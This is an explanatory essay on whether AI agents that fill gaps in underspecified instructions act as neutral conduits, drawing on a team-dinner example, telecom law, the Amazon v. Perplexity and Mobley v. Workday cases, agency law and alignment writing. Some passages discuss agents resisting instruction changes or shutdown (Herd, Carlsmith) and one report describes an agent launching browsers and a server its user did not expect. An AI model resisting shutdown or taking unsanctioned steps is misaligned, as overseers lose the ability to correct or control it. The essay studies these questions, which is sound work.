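# AI agents' discretion and the comparison with neutral conduits

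## What a conduit does and what an agent does

A telephone network carries a caller's words to the number the caller dialled. An AI agent is an AI system, usually a language model with access to tools such as a web browser, a calendar and a payment card, that takes a goal from a person and carries out a series of actions to reach it. Someone who phones a restaurant has already decided which one to call and what to ask for, whereas someone who tells an agent to arrange a dinner leaves most of those decisions to the agent. The comparison comes up in arguments about whose values AI systems act on, because some people hold that an AI that merely follows instructions is as neutral as a phone line.

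Older software fits the comparison with a neutral conduit better than an agent does. Cheong, Hua and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that for most of the history of computing, a user specified an action and the program executed it, as when a spreadsheet recalculates its cells after someone edits a formula. An agent accepts a goal, splits it into subtasks, picks tools for them and revises the plan as results come in. Their example is a user who asks for a flight home that lands before a daughter's recital, and for a new dentist appointment if the old one conflicts. They write that "the human specifies ends, and the system chooses means", and the dispute over the conduit comparison is about that choice of means.

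### Three tests for a conduit

A conduit is a service that meets three tests: the user chooses the content, the user chooses the endpoints, and the content isn't changed on the way. These tests follow from the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, which defines telecommunications as transmitting information "of the user's choosing" between "points specified by the user", "without change in the form or content of the information as sent and received".

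The definition does not mention the route. A telephone company decides which exchanges and cables a call passes through, the caller has no say in it, and nobody thinks the company has interfered with the call, because one route is as good as another to the caller. Freedom to choose therefore stops a service from being a conduit only if the choice affects something in which the user has a stake. For the same reason, an instruction counts as underspecified only if several *materially* different courses of action would satisfy it. Booking a table at 7:00 and booking one at 7:05, for example, are not materially different for most purposes.

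The U.S. Code also has a separate category, the "information service", which covers offering a capability for generating, transforming, processing or retrieving information via telecommunications. An AI agent looks much more like an information service than like a phone line. How a regulator would classify an agent is a legal question and doesn't settle questions about values, but lawmakers did distinguish carrying information from working on it.

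### Instructions, intentions and values

Developers can train an agent toward different aims, and the conduit comparison suits some of these aims better than others. One aim is instruction-following, which means that an AI does what its principal (the person or body it acts for) tells it to do, as the principal meant it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes doing what a person says from doing what the person intends, and recalls King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. Gabriel reports a fairly clear consensus among technical researchers against obedience this literal.

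An AI is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its principal wants. The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave the standard formulation in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), and he emphasized the word "tries". An assistant who buys apples in the mistaken belief that the boss prefers them to oranges is still aligned, because the assistant was trying to get what the boss wanted. Christiano admitted that the definition was extremely imprecise, and he thought the phrase "what H wants", where H is the human operator, was even more troublesome than "trying".

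Value alignment goes further by having the AI act on good or widely shared values, not only on any one principal's wishes. One reason for this is that principals sometimes want harmful or foolish things. Gabriel argues that there may be reasons to limit the role of a person's intentions, no matter how well an AI can follow them.

Gabriel raises the familiar objection to value alignment that somebody has to pick the values. People hold reasonable but conflicting beliefs about how to live, he writes, so building AI on a single moral doctrine would impose it on everyone who rejects it, and with a powerful technology this could lead to domination. He looks instead for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept as fair.

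In 2026 the US government made a much blunter version of the objection. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, had published a "constitution" setting out the character it wants Claude to have. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a disagreement over a defense deal. Under Secretary of Defense Emil Michael defended the label on CNBC on March 12, according to The Bridge Chronicle's *Pentagon CTO Warns Anthropic’s Claude AI Could ‘Pollute’ US Military Supply Chain* (2026). Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic’s ‘Soul’ Creates a Supply-Chain Risk* quotes him objecting to "a different policy preference that is baked into the model". The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain* reports his claim that soldiers could end up with ineffective weapons and body armor as a result. Anthropic disputed the designation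 and took legal action. Gizmodo's reporter found the Pentagon's argument hard to reconcile with the military's continuing use of Claude.

Klaassen and Schroeder (2026) raise a different concern about the same document in *The Code Is Not the Law*. They argue that the language of constitutions and virtue may obscure who has the power to shape the AI's behavior and who is accountable for it. A reader could share this concern and still agree with every value on Anthropic's list.

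These are all forms of the charge of developer-imposed values, meaning values that reach users because the company that built the system chose them or trained them in. One reply is to give up value alignment and build agents that follow instructions. If the system only carries out what users ask, then the values at work are the users' own, and the company imposes its outlook on them no more than a telephone company does. (A similar comparison lies behind the argument that language models should be common carriers, open to any lawful use.)

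The conduit reply gets some support from work on alignment. Seth Herd (2024), in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, recommends instruction-following for the first AGIs (artificial general intelligences, or AI systems with abilities about as broad as a person's) because it avoids the hard problem of specifying human values precisely and stably. But avoiding that problem doesn't make a system neutral, since a developer who never writes down a list of values may still build one that favors some outcomes over others. Herd also acknowledges drawbacks to instruction-following. In *Conflating value alignment and intent alignment is causing confusion*, he calls value alignment better "almost by definition" and says a huge downside of the alternative is that it leaves fallible, selfish humans in charge. The conduit reply needs a stronger premise than his,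 that the agent *only* carries out what users ask, and an ordinary office errand is enough to call that premise into question.

### A team dinner

Suppose a manager types, "Book a team dinner near the office on Thursday and tell everyone." The team has eight people, and the agent can see their calendars, search for restaurants, pay by card and send email.

The agent begins with the calendars. The instruction specifies the day but not the hour, and no hour suits everyone. One colleague is still in a meeting at six, and another has to be home with a child by eight, so the agent has to choose whom to inconvenience. It then has to choose a restaurant. "Near the office" rules out the far side of the city but leaves thirty places, which the agent might narrow down by customer ratings, noise, cuisine or whichever listings the search tool returns first.

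Two restaurants remain. One costs $40 a head and has only one side dish that the team's one vegan could eat. The other has a proper vegan menu and costs $55 a head, or $120 more for the whole table. Nothing in the manager's sentence helps the agent choose between them. Suppose the agent picks the second, which requires a nonrefundable $100 deposit. "Book" surely permits the agent to make a reservation, but it is less clear whether it permits spending $100 of the company's money.

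Then the agent writes to "everyone". That probably means the eight team members, but it could also include a contractor who sits with them and a colleague on parental leave. The email could explain the choice of restaurant, which would tell the whole team about one person's diet. It could also mention the price, or that the timing didn't suit the colleague with the child.

| Step | What the instruction settles | Does the user pick the endpoint? | Does the user pick the content? | Does it arrive unchanged? |
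|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading calendars | The day, and roughly whose calendars | Yes, as a group | No, the agent decides what to look for | No, the entries become a proposed hour |
| Filtering restaurants | The rough area | No | No, apart from the area | No, thirty listings become two |
| Weighing price against diet | Nothing | No, this step picks the restaurant | No | The test does not apply, since the agent sends nothing |
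| Paying the deposit | That there should be a booking | No, the payee depends on the agent's choice | No, the restaurant sets the sum and the agent accepts it | Yes, once the agent has approved the sum |
| Telling everyone | That the team should hear about it | Yes, by description | The subject, but not the wording | No, the manager's sentence becomes an email |

No step passes all three tests. The email comes fairly close, and a small change in the request would make it pass. If the manager had dictated the text and listed the addresses, the agent would have sent the manager's words, unaltered, to the people the manager chose. The same system can therefore be a conduit for one request and not for another, depending on how much the user has already decided.

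The errand also involves real conduits. The mail network carries the agent's email unchanged, and the card network carries its payment. But the agent wrote the email and approved the payment, so its role on these networks is like that of a caller on a telephone network. It specifies the points and chooses the information.

None of this shows that the agent has values. A pocket calculator returns a number that its user never typed in, and a translation program changes every word it receives, so both fail the tests, but few people would say that a calculator has values. The tests do show that the conduit reply needs more than the comparison with a phone line. It also needs an argument about where the agent's choices come from. The user is only one possible source. Cheong and colleagues list the company that trains the model, the one that hosts it, the developer who builds the application and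 the tools the agent calls. They note that each can build in commercial or safety preferences that diverge from the user's interests.

### Discretion, and things that resemble it

Discretion is an agent's freedom to choose among the actions its instructions leave open. A dinner the manager dislikes can also have several other causes, and they affect the dispute differently.

If the agent books Wednesday, it has made an error because the instruction specified the day. An agent can also make errors in the part of a task left to its discretion. An agent that picks a seafood restaurant for the vegan colleague's sake, believing she eats fish, resembles Christiano's apple-buyer because better information would fix the result without changing what the agent was trying to do. If the agent knows about her diet and saves the $120 anyway, it hasn't made a factual mistake.

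An agent might also refuse to open colleagues' private calendar entries or to book a bar. Users notice a developer's policy most easily when the agent refuses, so refusals take up much of the public argument. But even if a developer removed every refusal, the agent would still have to choose between the two restaurants.

Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same request may produce different bookings on different days. A single booking is therefore weak evidence of the agent's tendencies. But if the agent picks the cheaper restaurant in ninety runs out of a hundred, that is a default, meaning a choice the agent tends to make when neither the instruction nor the context determines it.

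The gap can be of two kinds. The manager may hate noisy restaurants but not have said so, in which case the manager has a preference that the agent can try to discover. Or the manager may have forgotten that anyone on the team is vegan and have no view about the $120 at all. Gabriel, drawing on the philosopher Michael Bratman, observes that intentions are typically partial and belong to larger plans, which people fill in later as the need arises. An agent working quickly may need a decision that its principal has not yet made.

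### The question and four answers

Suppose developers train an agent only to follow instructions. A user gives it an underspecified instruction, and it carries the instruction out without error and without refusing any part of it. Does its choice among the courses of action the instruction leaves open necessarily express values of its own?

The word "necessarily" makes a yes hard to prove. Tests can show that today's agents lean towards cheap restaurants, early dinners or telling people too much, but not that every possible agent must have some lean of this sort. One workable design in which all the choices came from the user would be enough to make the answer no, even if nobody sold it.

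"Own" is harder, since it might refer to a stable tendency in choice, the criteria used in deciding or commitments that the system holds as its own, and the answer may vary with the sense. The word also distinguishes the system's values from those of the people around it. If the developer earned a commission from a booking platform and made the agent favour that platform's restaurants, the manager would not be dealing with a conduit, even if the agent had no values of its own in any demanding sense. Answering no to the question would therefore not be enough to defend the conduit reply.

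There are four main positions. The first is that the agent is still the user's tool, however many steps it takes by itself, and that what it does to carry out a request counts as the user's own action. The second is that the agent has discretion but can use it to serve the user's intent. This fits the computer scientist Boaz Barak's belief, in *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025), that people can build AIs that follow "the words and intent of our instructions". The third is that an agent can never infer the user's intent for every choice, so it has to make some choices using value judgments that the user did not supply. The fourth is mainly about what developers should do. It holds that the companies that build agents should deliberately choose and publish the values that guide these choices, since some values will guide them anyway.

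## The view that the agent is still the user's tool

People who regard an agent as the user's tool would say that the manager booked the team dinner, just as a driver, not the car, makes the trip to work. An automatic transmission picks the gears, but nobody asks whose values determine its choices.

The case for this view starts with the user's control. The manager decided that there would be a dinner, can check the booking and cancel it, and can stop the agent halfway. The agent chooses only the steps for arranging the dinner, which is a technical matter because one step is better than another only if it serves the user's goal better. If the agent kept making choices the manager disliked, the manager could correct it or switch to another product, so a manager who keeps using it has endorsed the way it works. The view also keeps responsibility with a person, since users who could disown whatever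 their software did at their request would have an excuse for almost anything.

The view is right about much of what an agent does. The order in which it opens the eight calendars matters no more to the manager than the route of a phone call. But choosing between the two restaurants meant weighing $120 against a colleague's dinner, and there the view relies on the manager's acceptance of the result. How much that acceptance counts depends on what the manager knew. In agency law, which governs people who act for others, a principal who approves an unauthorized act without knowing the material facts generally isn't bound by that approval. A manager who reads "table for eight, Thursday, 6:30, deposit paid" has approved a booking, but the message doesn't mention the cheaper restaurant, so the manager has had no chance to approve or reject the trade. The power to stop the agent has the same weakness,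 because the manager can stop a step only if they know about it beforehand.

### The thesis that technology is neutral

The tool view draws support from an older philosophical thesis that technology is value-neutral. The thesis holds that values belong to the people who make and use things and never to the things themselves. A kitchen knife, for example, serves a cook and a murderer equally well. The philosopher Joseph Pitt defended the thesis in a 2014 essay that took its title from the slogan "Guns don't kill, people kill".

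Critics reply that a design can favor some people over others before anyone uses it. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner described bridges over Long Island parkways that were too low for buses. He believed that the planner Robert Moses wanted them low to keep poor and Black New Yorkers away from the beaches. Historians have since disputed the story, but a design can exclude people whatever the designer intended, as steps exclude wheelchair users.

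Someone could accept that knives and even bridges are neutral and still think an agent is a different case, because it makes a selection that the user would otherwise have had to make. The knife's user decides where every cut goes, and the bridge's designer fixed its height once, for all vehicles. An agent compares particular options that its user and designer may never have seen, and picks one.

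Defenders of neutrality have a good answer to this. A machine in a packing plant also selects when it drops undersized apples, but nobody thinks the machine cares about size. Somebody at the plant set the threshold. An agent's criteria are much harder to trace because they come from its training data, its developer's instructions and the tools it uses, but people produced all of these, even if nobody intended the result. This answer defends the neutrality thesis but gives little support to the view that the agent is the user's tool. If only people have values, then any values behind the choice of restaurant belong to some person, but that person may not be the user, just as the person who set the threshold for the apples wasn't the shopper who buys them.

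### Open to any lawful use

Some people compare AI with the telephone network to argue about what customers may do with it. Vryonis, a blogger who writes as vrypan, argued in July 2026 that language models are becoming infrastructure and that their providers should become common carriers. Telephone companies could charge for access and recover what they had spent on their networks, but they couldn't decide who made lawful calls or what services other people built on the lines. Vryonis wants similar rules for AI, under which providers could charge as much as customers will pay, and customers could use the output they bought for any lawful purpose. His main example is distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one. He accepts that a right to distill would probably raise prices in the short term, since a provider that sold its output below cost would be subsidizing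 its future competitors.

A customer could have every right Vryonis proposes and still have no say in how the output was produced. Vryonis also expects providers to compete on the quality of their models, which makes sense only if different models handle the same request differently, whereas two telephone companies carry the same words.

The Pentagon's demand in its 2026 dispute with Anthropic, to be free to use AI for "all lawful purposes", also concerned limits on use. That phrase covers which tasks the military may give a system, not how the system carries them out. Suppose a company agreed, and an officer then asked its agent to plan deliveries to two bases with too few trucks for both. The request and every sensible plan would be lawful, but the agent would still have to choose which base to send the trucks to first. Under Secretary Michael's separate complaint about a policy preference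 built into the model is closer to the issue of discretion, and no contract term about permitted uses would address it.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

A federal appeals court considered a version of the tool view in 2026. The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for its user. In an October 2025 letter, Amazon (2025) demanded that AI agents act transparently in its store and accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to have the Assistant identify itself through a "user-agent string", a line of text that would have let Amazon recognize and block it.

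Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. In March 2026 a district judge granted a preliminary injunction that barred Perplexity from letting users use the Assistant on Amazon while the case went on. The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction on August 4.

Much in the case depended on which computer did what. The judges singled out the description in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) for its clarity. EFF, a digital-rights group, filed the brief with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity. The brief describes Comet as having three parts. The browser runs on the user's own computer and fetches pages from Amazon, as any browser would. The Assistant runs inside the browser, reads the page on display and sends information about it to Perplexity, along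 with the user's instructions. AI systems on Perplexity's servers then work out what to do next and send instructions back. Only the browser communicates with Amazon, and the user's password never goes to Perplexity's servers.

Perplexity argued that it had not entered Amazon's computers, because none of its own machines had contacted them. It also argued that any intent to enter password-protected pages was the user's, since the Assistant acted at the user's direction, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) adds that Perplexity compared the Assistant to the browser feature that fills in a saved address or card number. Amazon answered that servers that send the Assistant instructions for navigating the store are not passive.

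In the *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), the ACLU and the Knight First Amendment Institute based their argument on users' permission. They said the Assistant acts at users' "behest and with their consent" and opens only information that those users may already see. They wanted to protect journalists and researchers who use software to collect data from websites, and they quoted an earlier court's comparison of such software to a tape recorder that replaces written notes. In most cases, they said, the software does nothing that a person couldn't do by hand.

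These comparisons fit some of the Assistant's work better than the rest. Autofill enters an address that the user saved, and a tape recorder records whatever people say in the room. If a user asks the Assistant to buy running shoes under $100, though, it may have to choose among dozens of pairs. The user could have bought shoes without the Assistant, but might have picked a different pair. The user's right to buy any pair in the store doesn't explain why the Assistant picked one over another, because it covers them all equally.

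The Ninth Circuit judges found that Perplexity itself did not communicate with Amazon's servers. They concluded that the user, rather than Perplexity, gained access with the Assistant's help. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes them as writing that, however advanced the Assistant may be, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve ambiguities in criminal statutes in favor of the defendant. They feared that Amazon's reading could make criminals of ordinary users.

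Supporters of the tool view welcomed the result. EFF summed it up as a finding that users, not Perplexity, operate the tool, and a lawyer quoted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* called it "a win for user control".

But the holding depended heavily on the system's architecture. Wilson Sonsini advises companies that offer agents to avoid direct connections between their own servers and the websites their customers visit, and Ropes & Gray warns that a court might rule differently on a system that doesn't connect through the user's device. If Perplexity moved the browser from the user's laptop to its own data center and changed nothing else, the Assistant would compare the same shoes by the same criteria and buy the same pair, but Perplexity might now be the one accessing Amazon. Because the legal answer could change while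 the choice of shoes stayed the same, it can't show where that choice came from. The two sides also didn't disagree much about who worked out the steps. EFF, arguing for Perplexity, wrote that the company's AI systems determine the "appropriate actions" to carry out a request.

The judges kept their ruling narrow. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," they wrote, and they left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the Assistant's actions under other laws, including tort law. ZwillGen notes that they also declined to decide whether a developer with more control over its agent could itself be accessing a website. The judges added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service with users. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, commented below McCarthy's post that he expects courts to look closely at what providers do to help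 their users, and to treat a provider as the actor once it crosses a line that nobody has yet defined.

Amazon had complained that the Assistant made shopping on its site worse. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the judges thought customers would hold the Assistant responsible for this because they had chosen to use it. This lends some support to the idea that people who choose a tool accept its faults, although customers who blame the Assistant are not really treating its choices as their own.

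All of this came at a preliminary stage, when the question was whether Amazon was likely to win. On September 10, the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues in the district court.

### Mobley v. Workday

Another federal case in California depends on what the software decides. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with software from Workday. Every company rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. In *Algorithm as Agent*, Chang (2026) traces the case since then.

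Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination, covers employers and "any agent" of an employer. Mobley argued that if employers had handed part of their hiring to Workday, then Workday was their legal agent and directly liable for discrimination. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let him use this theory for his claims of disparate impact, which concern practices that disproportionately harm a protected group, even unintentionally. Lin reasoned that the software, as the complaint described it, took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than just applying the employers' criteria "in a rote way".

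Lin contrasted this with an employer who uses a spreadsheet to sort workers by date of birth and filter out everyone over forty. The spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, even though the discrimination is obvious. The difference is who chose the criterion. The employer with the spreadsheet decided to exclude older workers and used the software only to sort them, so the tool view fits that case. An employer who asks for the best candidates leaves someone else to decide much of what "best" means.

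Lin was deciding only whether the lawsuit could continue, so she took Mobley's allegations as true. The legal agent in his theory is Workday, a company, so she did not need to decide whether software can act for anyone or hold values. A vendor could become an employer's legal agent without caring who gets the job.

The case bears on two arguments for the tool view, that the user can stop the system and that the user accepts its results. Employers can't inspect Workday's decision rules, but they can turn features off, override a result or cancel the contract. Chang argues that these powers make an employer a principal. He relies on the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American agency law, under which a person can be a legal agent even if the principal has no right to control that person's professional judgment. A principal also keeps the right of control even if it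 never uses it. So an employer's ability to step in doesn't make Workday a tool, just as a client's ability to fire a lawyer doesn't make the lawyer one.

As for acceptance, Chang considers software that ranks candidates for a recruiter, who makes the final decision. If recruiters almost never override the ranking, he would treat it as the decision. If they treat it as one consideration among several, he would not consider the vendor a legal agent. This is his proposal, not settled law, but it sensibly focuses on how recruiters use the ranking. Similarly, a manager who reads and questions an agent's three restaurant suggestions does much more of the choosing than one who taps "confirm" every time.

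The case has grown since the 2024 ruling. In May 2025 Lin allowed other applicants to join the age-discrimination claim as a group, after Workday disclosed that it had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. In January 2026 Workday challenged that claim, arguing that a precedent letting job applicants sue over disparate impact by age rested on judicial deference to a federal agency, which the Supreme Court ended in 2024. The district court said the precedent did not depend on deference. On March 27, 2026 Workday asked to appeal the point early, and Mobley's side filed a third amended complaint, which describes Workday as exercising authority that employers had delegated to it. Writing in September, Chang expected the case to reach summary judgment, a ruling on the evidence without a trial, within the next few years. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

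The two cases don't contradict each other. The judges in the CFAA case had to decide who entered a computer, while Lin had to decide who was performing an employer's function under Title VII. A company could design one system so that the user counts as accessing the website under the CFAA and the company counts as making hiring decisions under Title VII.

### Messengers, legal agents and clerks

Lawyers distinguished carrying a message from deciding its content long before software existed. German law, for example, separates a messenger from a legal agent. A messenger delivers a declaration that someone else has already formed, such as "I accept your offer of 500 euros for the piano". A legal agent forms the declaration, perhaps after haggling, and makes it in the principal's name. Germany's civil code applies the same rule to garbled messages whether a person or a facility transmitted them,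 so it treats a careless errand boy and a faulty telegraph line alike, as conduits.

The code separates the person bound by a contract from the person whose thinking produced it. A contract made by a legal agent binds the principal exactly as if the principal had signed it. But when a court needs to know whether a mistake lay behind the contract, or what the buyer knew about the piano's cracked soundboard, it looks first to the mind of the legal agent, who made the decision. If the principal gave specific instructions, the principal's own knowledge counts as well, and the principal's mind gets more weight as the instructions become more specific.

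American courts draw a related distinction between public officials' ministerial and discretionary duties. A duty is ministerial if the law prescribes exactly what the official must do, such as issuing a license to everyone who meets the listed conditions, and discretionary if the official has to use judgment. Agency law has traditionally applied the same distinction to delegation. A human agent may pass mechanical work to someone else, but not work that calls for judgment, because the principal chose to rely on that agent's judgment.

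The Supreme Court has refined the idea in cases about when people can sue the federal government for its employees' negligence. The government is immune for "discretionary functions", and under *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) a court asks first whether the employee had a choice, and then whether that kind of choice involves policy considerations. In *United States v. Gaubert* (1991) the Court gave the example of an official driving on government business. Driving takes constant discretion, but decisions about when to brake have nothing to do with policy, so the immunity doesn't apply.

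Gaubert's driver is the best example for the tool view. Like the driver, an agent may make hundreds of choices in an afternoon without weighing one person's interests against another's, so counting its choices reveals very little about its values. But the test applies to each choice separately. An agent that searches three listing sites before it finds a table is making the driver's kind of choice. Deciding whether a vegan colleague's dinner is worth $15 a head is much closer to setting policy, however many technical choices the agent also made that afternoon.

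### Whose act and whose values

The law often holds people responsible for choices they didn't make. A pizza chain may have to pay when its driver runs a red light on a delivery, even though the chain didn't choose to run it. Courts attribute the act to the chain for other reasons, such as compensating the victim and giving the chain a motive to train its drivers. The Ninth Circuit had similar reasons, including the purpose of an anti-hacking statute and the danger of exposing ordinary shoppers to prosecution. These may be excellent reasons, but they are not evidence about how the Assistant selects a product.

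One could get evidence about that by keeping the user, the request and the products on offer the same and replacing one company's agent with another's. If the second agent reliably buys different shoes, the difference can't have come from the user. Researchers have run very similar experiments with shopping agents. The legal attribution wouldn't change, because on the Ninth Circuit's reasoning the user accesses Amazon whether the Assistant buys the cheapest pair, the best-reviewed pair or a pair whose maker has paid for the preference.

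A supporter of the tool view could grant all of this and still argue that whoever sends out an agent should answer for what it does. That position is reasonable, and in many settings it may make good law. But it doesn't support the conduit reply, which was that developers impose no values because the values at work are the user's own. A user can be answerable for an agent's choice of shoes or restaurant even if they would have wanted a different one. To choose what the user would have wanted, the agent would have to follow what the user cares about, including things the user never mentioned.

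## The view that the agent's choices can follow the user's intent

People routinely follow each other's intent when a request leaves details out. Someone who goes out to get a friend a coffee brings back a cup of coffee, not a bag of raw beans, even though the friend never mentioned a cup. Schneier and Raghavan (2026) use this example in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* to argue that requests are always underspecified, and that people manage anyway because a reasonable person can make a reasonable guess or knows when to ask.

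Some researchers think an AI agent's choices can follow the user's intent. They grant that the agent chooses the restaurant for a manager's team dinner, but hold that a well-trained agent chooses as the manager would have. If they are right, the agent is not a conduit, but people still get what they wanted from the conduit comparison, because the booking reflects the manager's values even though the manager never looked at the two menus.

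### Doing what the principal means

In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, Herd explains his version of instruction-following, "do what I mean and check", by describing a good employee. When the boss asks for a set of reports for the first time, the employee repeats back which reports they will prepare, where the data will come from and when they will finish. If they have to raise sales of one product, they don't do it by taking customers from the company's other product. Even if they are quite sure that the boss, deep down, wants a vacation, they don't arrange one without asking.

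The vacation example shows how Herd's proposal differs from attempts to teach an AI a person's values. His agent learns what people tend to mean by what they say, and it doesn't act on theories about their deeper desires. He doesn't even want the agent to aim to be helpful, because it would then have to decide what counts as help.

Checking with the user matters as much as understanding the request. Schneier and Raghavan describe how the AI researcher Simon Willison asked Anthropic's Fable model to find out why a web app was showing an unwanted scroll bar. While he was away, the model launched browsers, built a screenshot tool and set up a local web server. It found the bug, so it had understood what he meant, but he had not expected most of the steps it took.

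Herd estimated in 2024 that language models already understood what people meant more than 90 percent of the time. A year later, in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, he had become less confident that instruction-following would be easy and more confident that developers would try it. Some of his worries were about who gives the orders, since the person who controls a powerful AI may be foolish or malicious, or may be a stranger who tricked it into obeying. Others concern discretion more directly. An agent whose goal is to complete its latest instruction has a reason to stop anyone from changing that instruction. Herd's best fix is to make the agent give higher priority to accepting the next instruction than to finishing the current one. But such an agent has a reason to resist being shut down, so it needs another standing order. He admits this feels like a clumsy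 hack.

He also points out that developers train models to predict text, refuse harmful requests and solve hard problems, as well as to follow instructions. He finds it hard to predict how these aims will combine in a system that can reason about its goals and remember its conclusions. An agent trained only to follow instructions is therefore an idealization. It is still worth studying, because if even that agent had to bring in its own values, real agents could hardly avoid doing so.

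In *Machines of Faithful Obedience*, Barak describes something close to this idealized agent. He imagines AIs whose only goal is maximum obedience to people's instructions. They wouldn't need any inherent love for humanity, but they would have to "reasonably generalize our intent into new situations". Nearly all the difficulty in the dinner example lies in generalizing the manager's intent. The manager intended a dinner, and the agent has to extend that intent to a choice between saving $120 and getting the vegan colleague a proper meal.

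Barak also wants people to be able to question such an AI and get a faithful account of its reasoning and choices at any level of detail. This would help with a weakness of the tool view, which is that a manager who reads only a confirmation message can't knowingly accept a trade-off. The manager could ask Barak's AI whether there had been a cheaper restaurant and get a true answer.

In the essay, he assumes without argument that such AIs are possible. He expects better and better approximations, with no guarantees, and worries most about partial success, where an AI seems good enough to deploy and its worst mistakes appear later. He also worries about full success, because a government staffed by perfectly obedient AIs would have no Edward Snowden to leak evidence of surveillance and no officer who refuses to launch a nuclear weapon. This fear makes sense only if an obedient AI would carry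 out its principal's values, including the bad ones, without adding any that might hold it back.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that developers should aim for AI that follows instructions safely rather than "sovereign" AI, whose values would be so good that people could let it shape the whole future without ever correcting it. A sovereign AI's values would have to be exactly right, whereas an instruction-following AI could have rather strange motivations and still behave well enough. He compares the instruction-following AI to software that classifies cat pictures reliably without seeing them the way people do.

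Carlsmith suggests that the AI should check whether each action open to it follows the instructions, and reject those that don't. It would obey an order to shut down, even though it could follow no orders afterward, because it would not be trying to follow as many instructions as possible over time. If its instructions were to pursue some long-term result, it would pursue that result because that is what following them means. An agent like this could search hard for a good vegan menu without caring about the colleague or her dinner. Carlsmith describes how an AI could work toward an end without being committed to it, which makes it harder to argue that every agent must have values in the most demanding sense.

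Carlsmith's test doesn't determine which restaurant the agent should book, because booking either the $40 place or the $55 place would follow the manager's instruction. Carlsmith is mainly concerned with AIs that seize power or resist shutdown, and a test that rejects forbidden actions suits that concern. To choose between two permitted actions, an agent also needs some idea of which one its principal would prefer.

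### A reasonable understanding of the principal's wishes

Human agents have always needed this too, and agency law has a standard for it. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a legal agent may do what the principal's words and conduct state or imply, along with whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. In an example from Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a teaching text, someone driving a package across the country for a principal may buy gasoline on the principal's behalf. In another, a legal agent is buying rare gaming books for a man named Paul, and the seller turns out to have bullied Paul in junior high. The agent may sign a purchase contract, but not one that sends Paul's claims over the bullying to arbitration.

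By this standard, an assistant who booked the $55 restaurant could probably pay its $100 deposit, which resembles the gasoline, if the choice of restaurant was reasonable.

The *Restatement* also gives priority to what the legal agent knows the principal means by a phrase. Without that knowledge, the agent should interpret the phrase as a reasonable person in the agent's position would, given the context and the duty of loyalty to the principal. For example, an assistant who knows that their manager uses "near the office" to mean four particular blocks should stay within them, but a new assistant who doesn't know this may rely on what most people would call near.

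Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, expects AI agents to need similar rules. He considers a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, without naming the site, the goods or the customers. He notes that principals sometimes leave instructions vague on purpose, because they expect a better-trained agent to judge the situation better when it arises. A legal agent must sometimes ask for clarification, but each question takes up some of the time the principal meant to save by delegating. Kolt suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about their principals' goals, since uncertain agents are more likely to ask.

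An example in Desai and Riedl (2026), *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, shows how much discretion the legal standard leaves an agent. At 3 p.m., a boss gives an assistant an urgent document that must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. the next day, then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. FedEx costs $150, UPS $100 and the Postal Service $75. Desai and Riedl conclude that the assistant probably had authority to use FedEx. But an assistant who reasonably trusted UPS to arrive on time would presumably have had authority to use UPS. A court could find either choice reasonable, even though one costs the boss $50 more.

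This is a sensible way to decide who pays for what. It doesn't show that either assistant made the boss's choice, because the standard permits a range of choices and each assistant may pick among them according to temperament.

### Assistance games

Computer scientists have a more exact model, which does produce a single choice. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, describes the model, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. A human and an AI assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on what the human wants. The theory represents what the human wants by a parameter, θ (theta), that only the human knows.

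The assistant starts with a prior, which is a probability for each value θ might have. It then watches what the human says and does. After each human action, it uses Bayes' rule to update the prior, multiplying the probability of each θ by how likely a person with that θ would have been to act that way and rescaling the results to add up to one. Finally, it takes the action with the highest expected reward, which is the average of the rewards under every possible θ, weighted by their probabilities.

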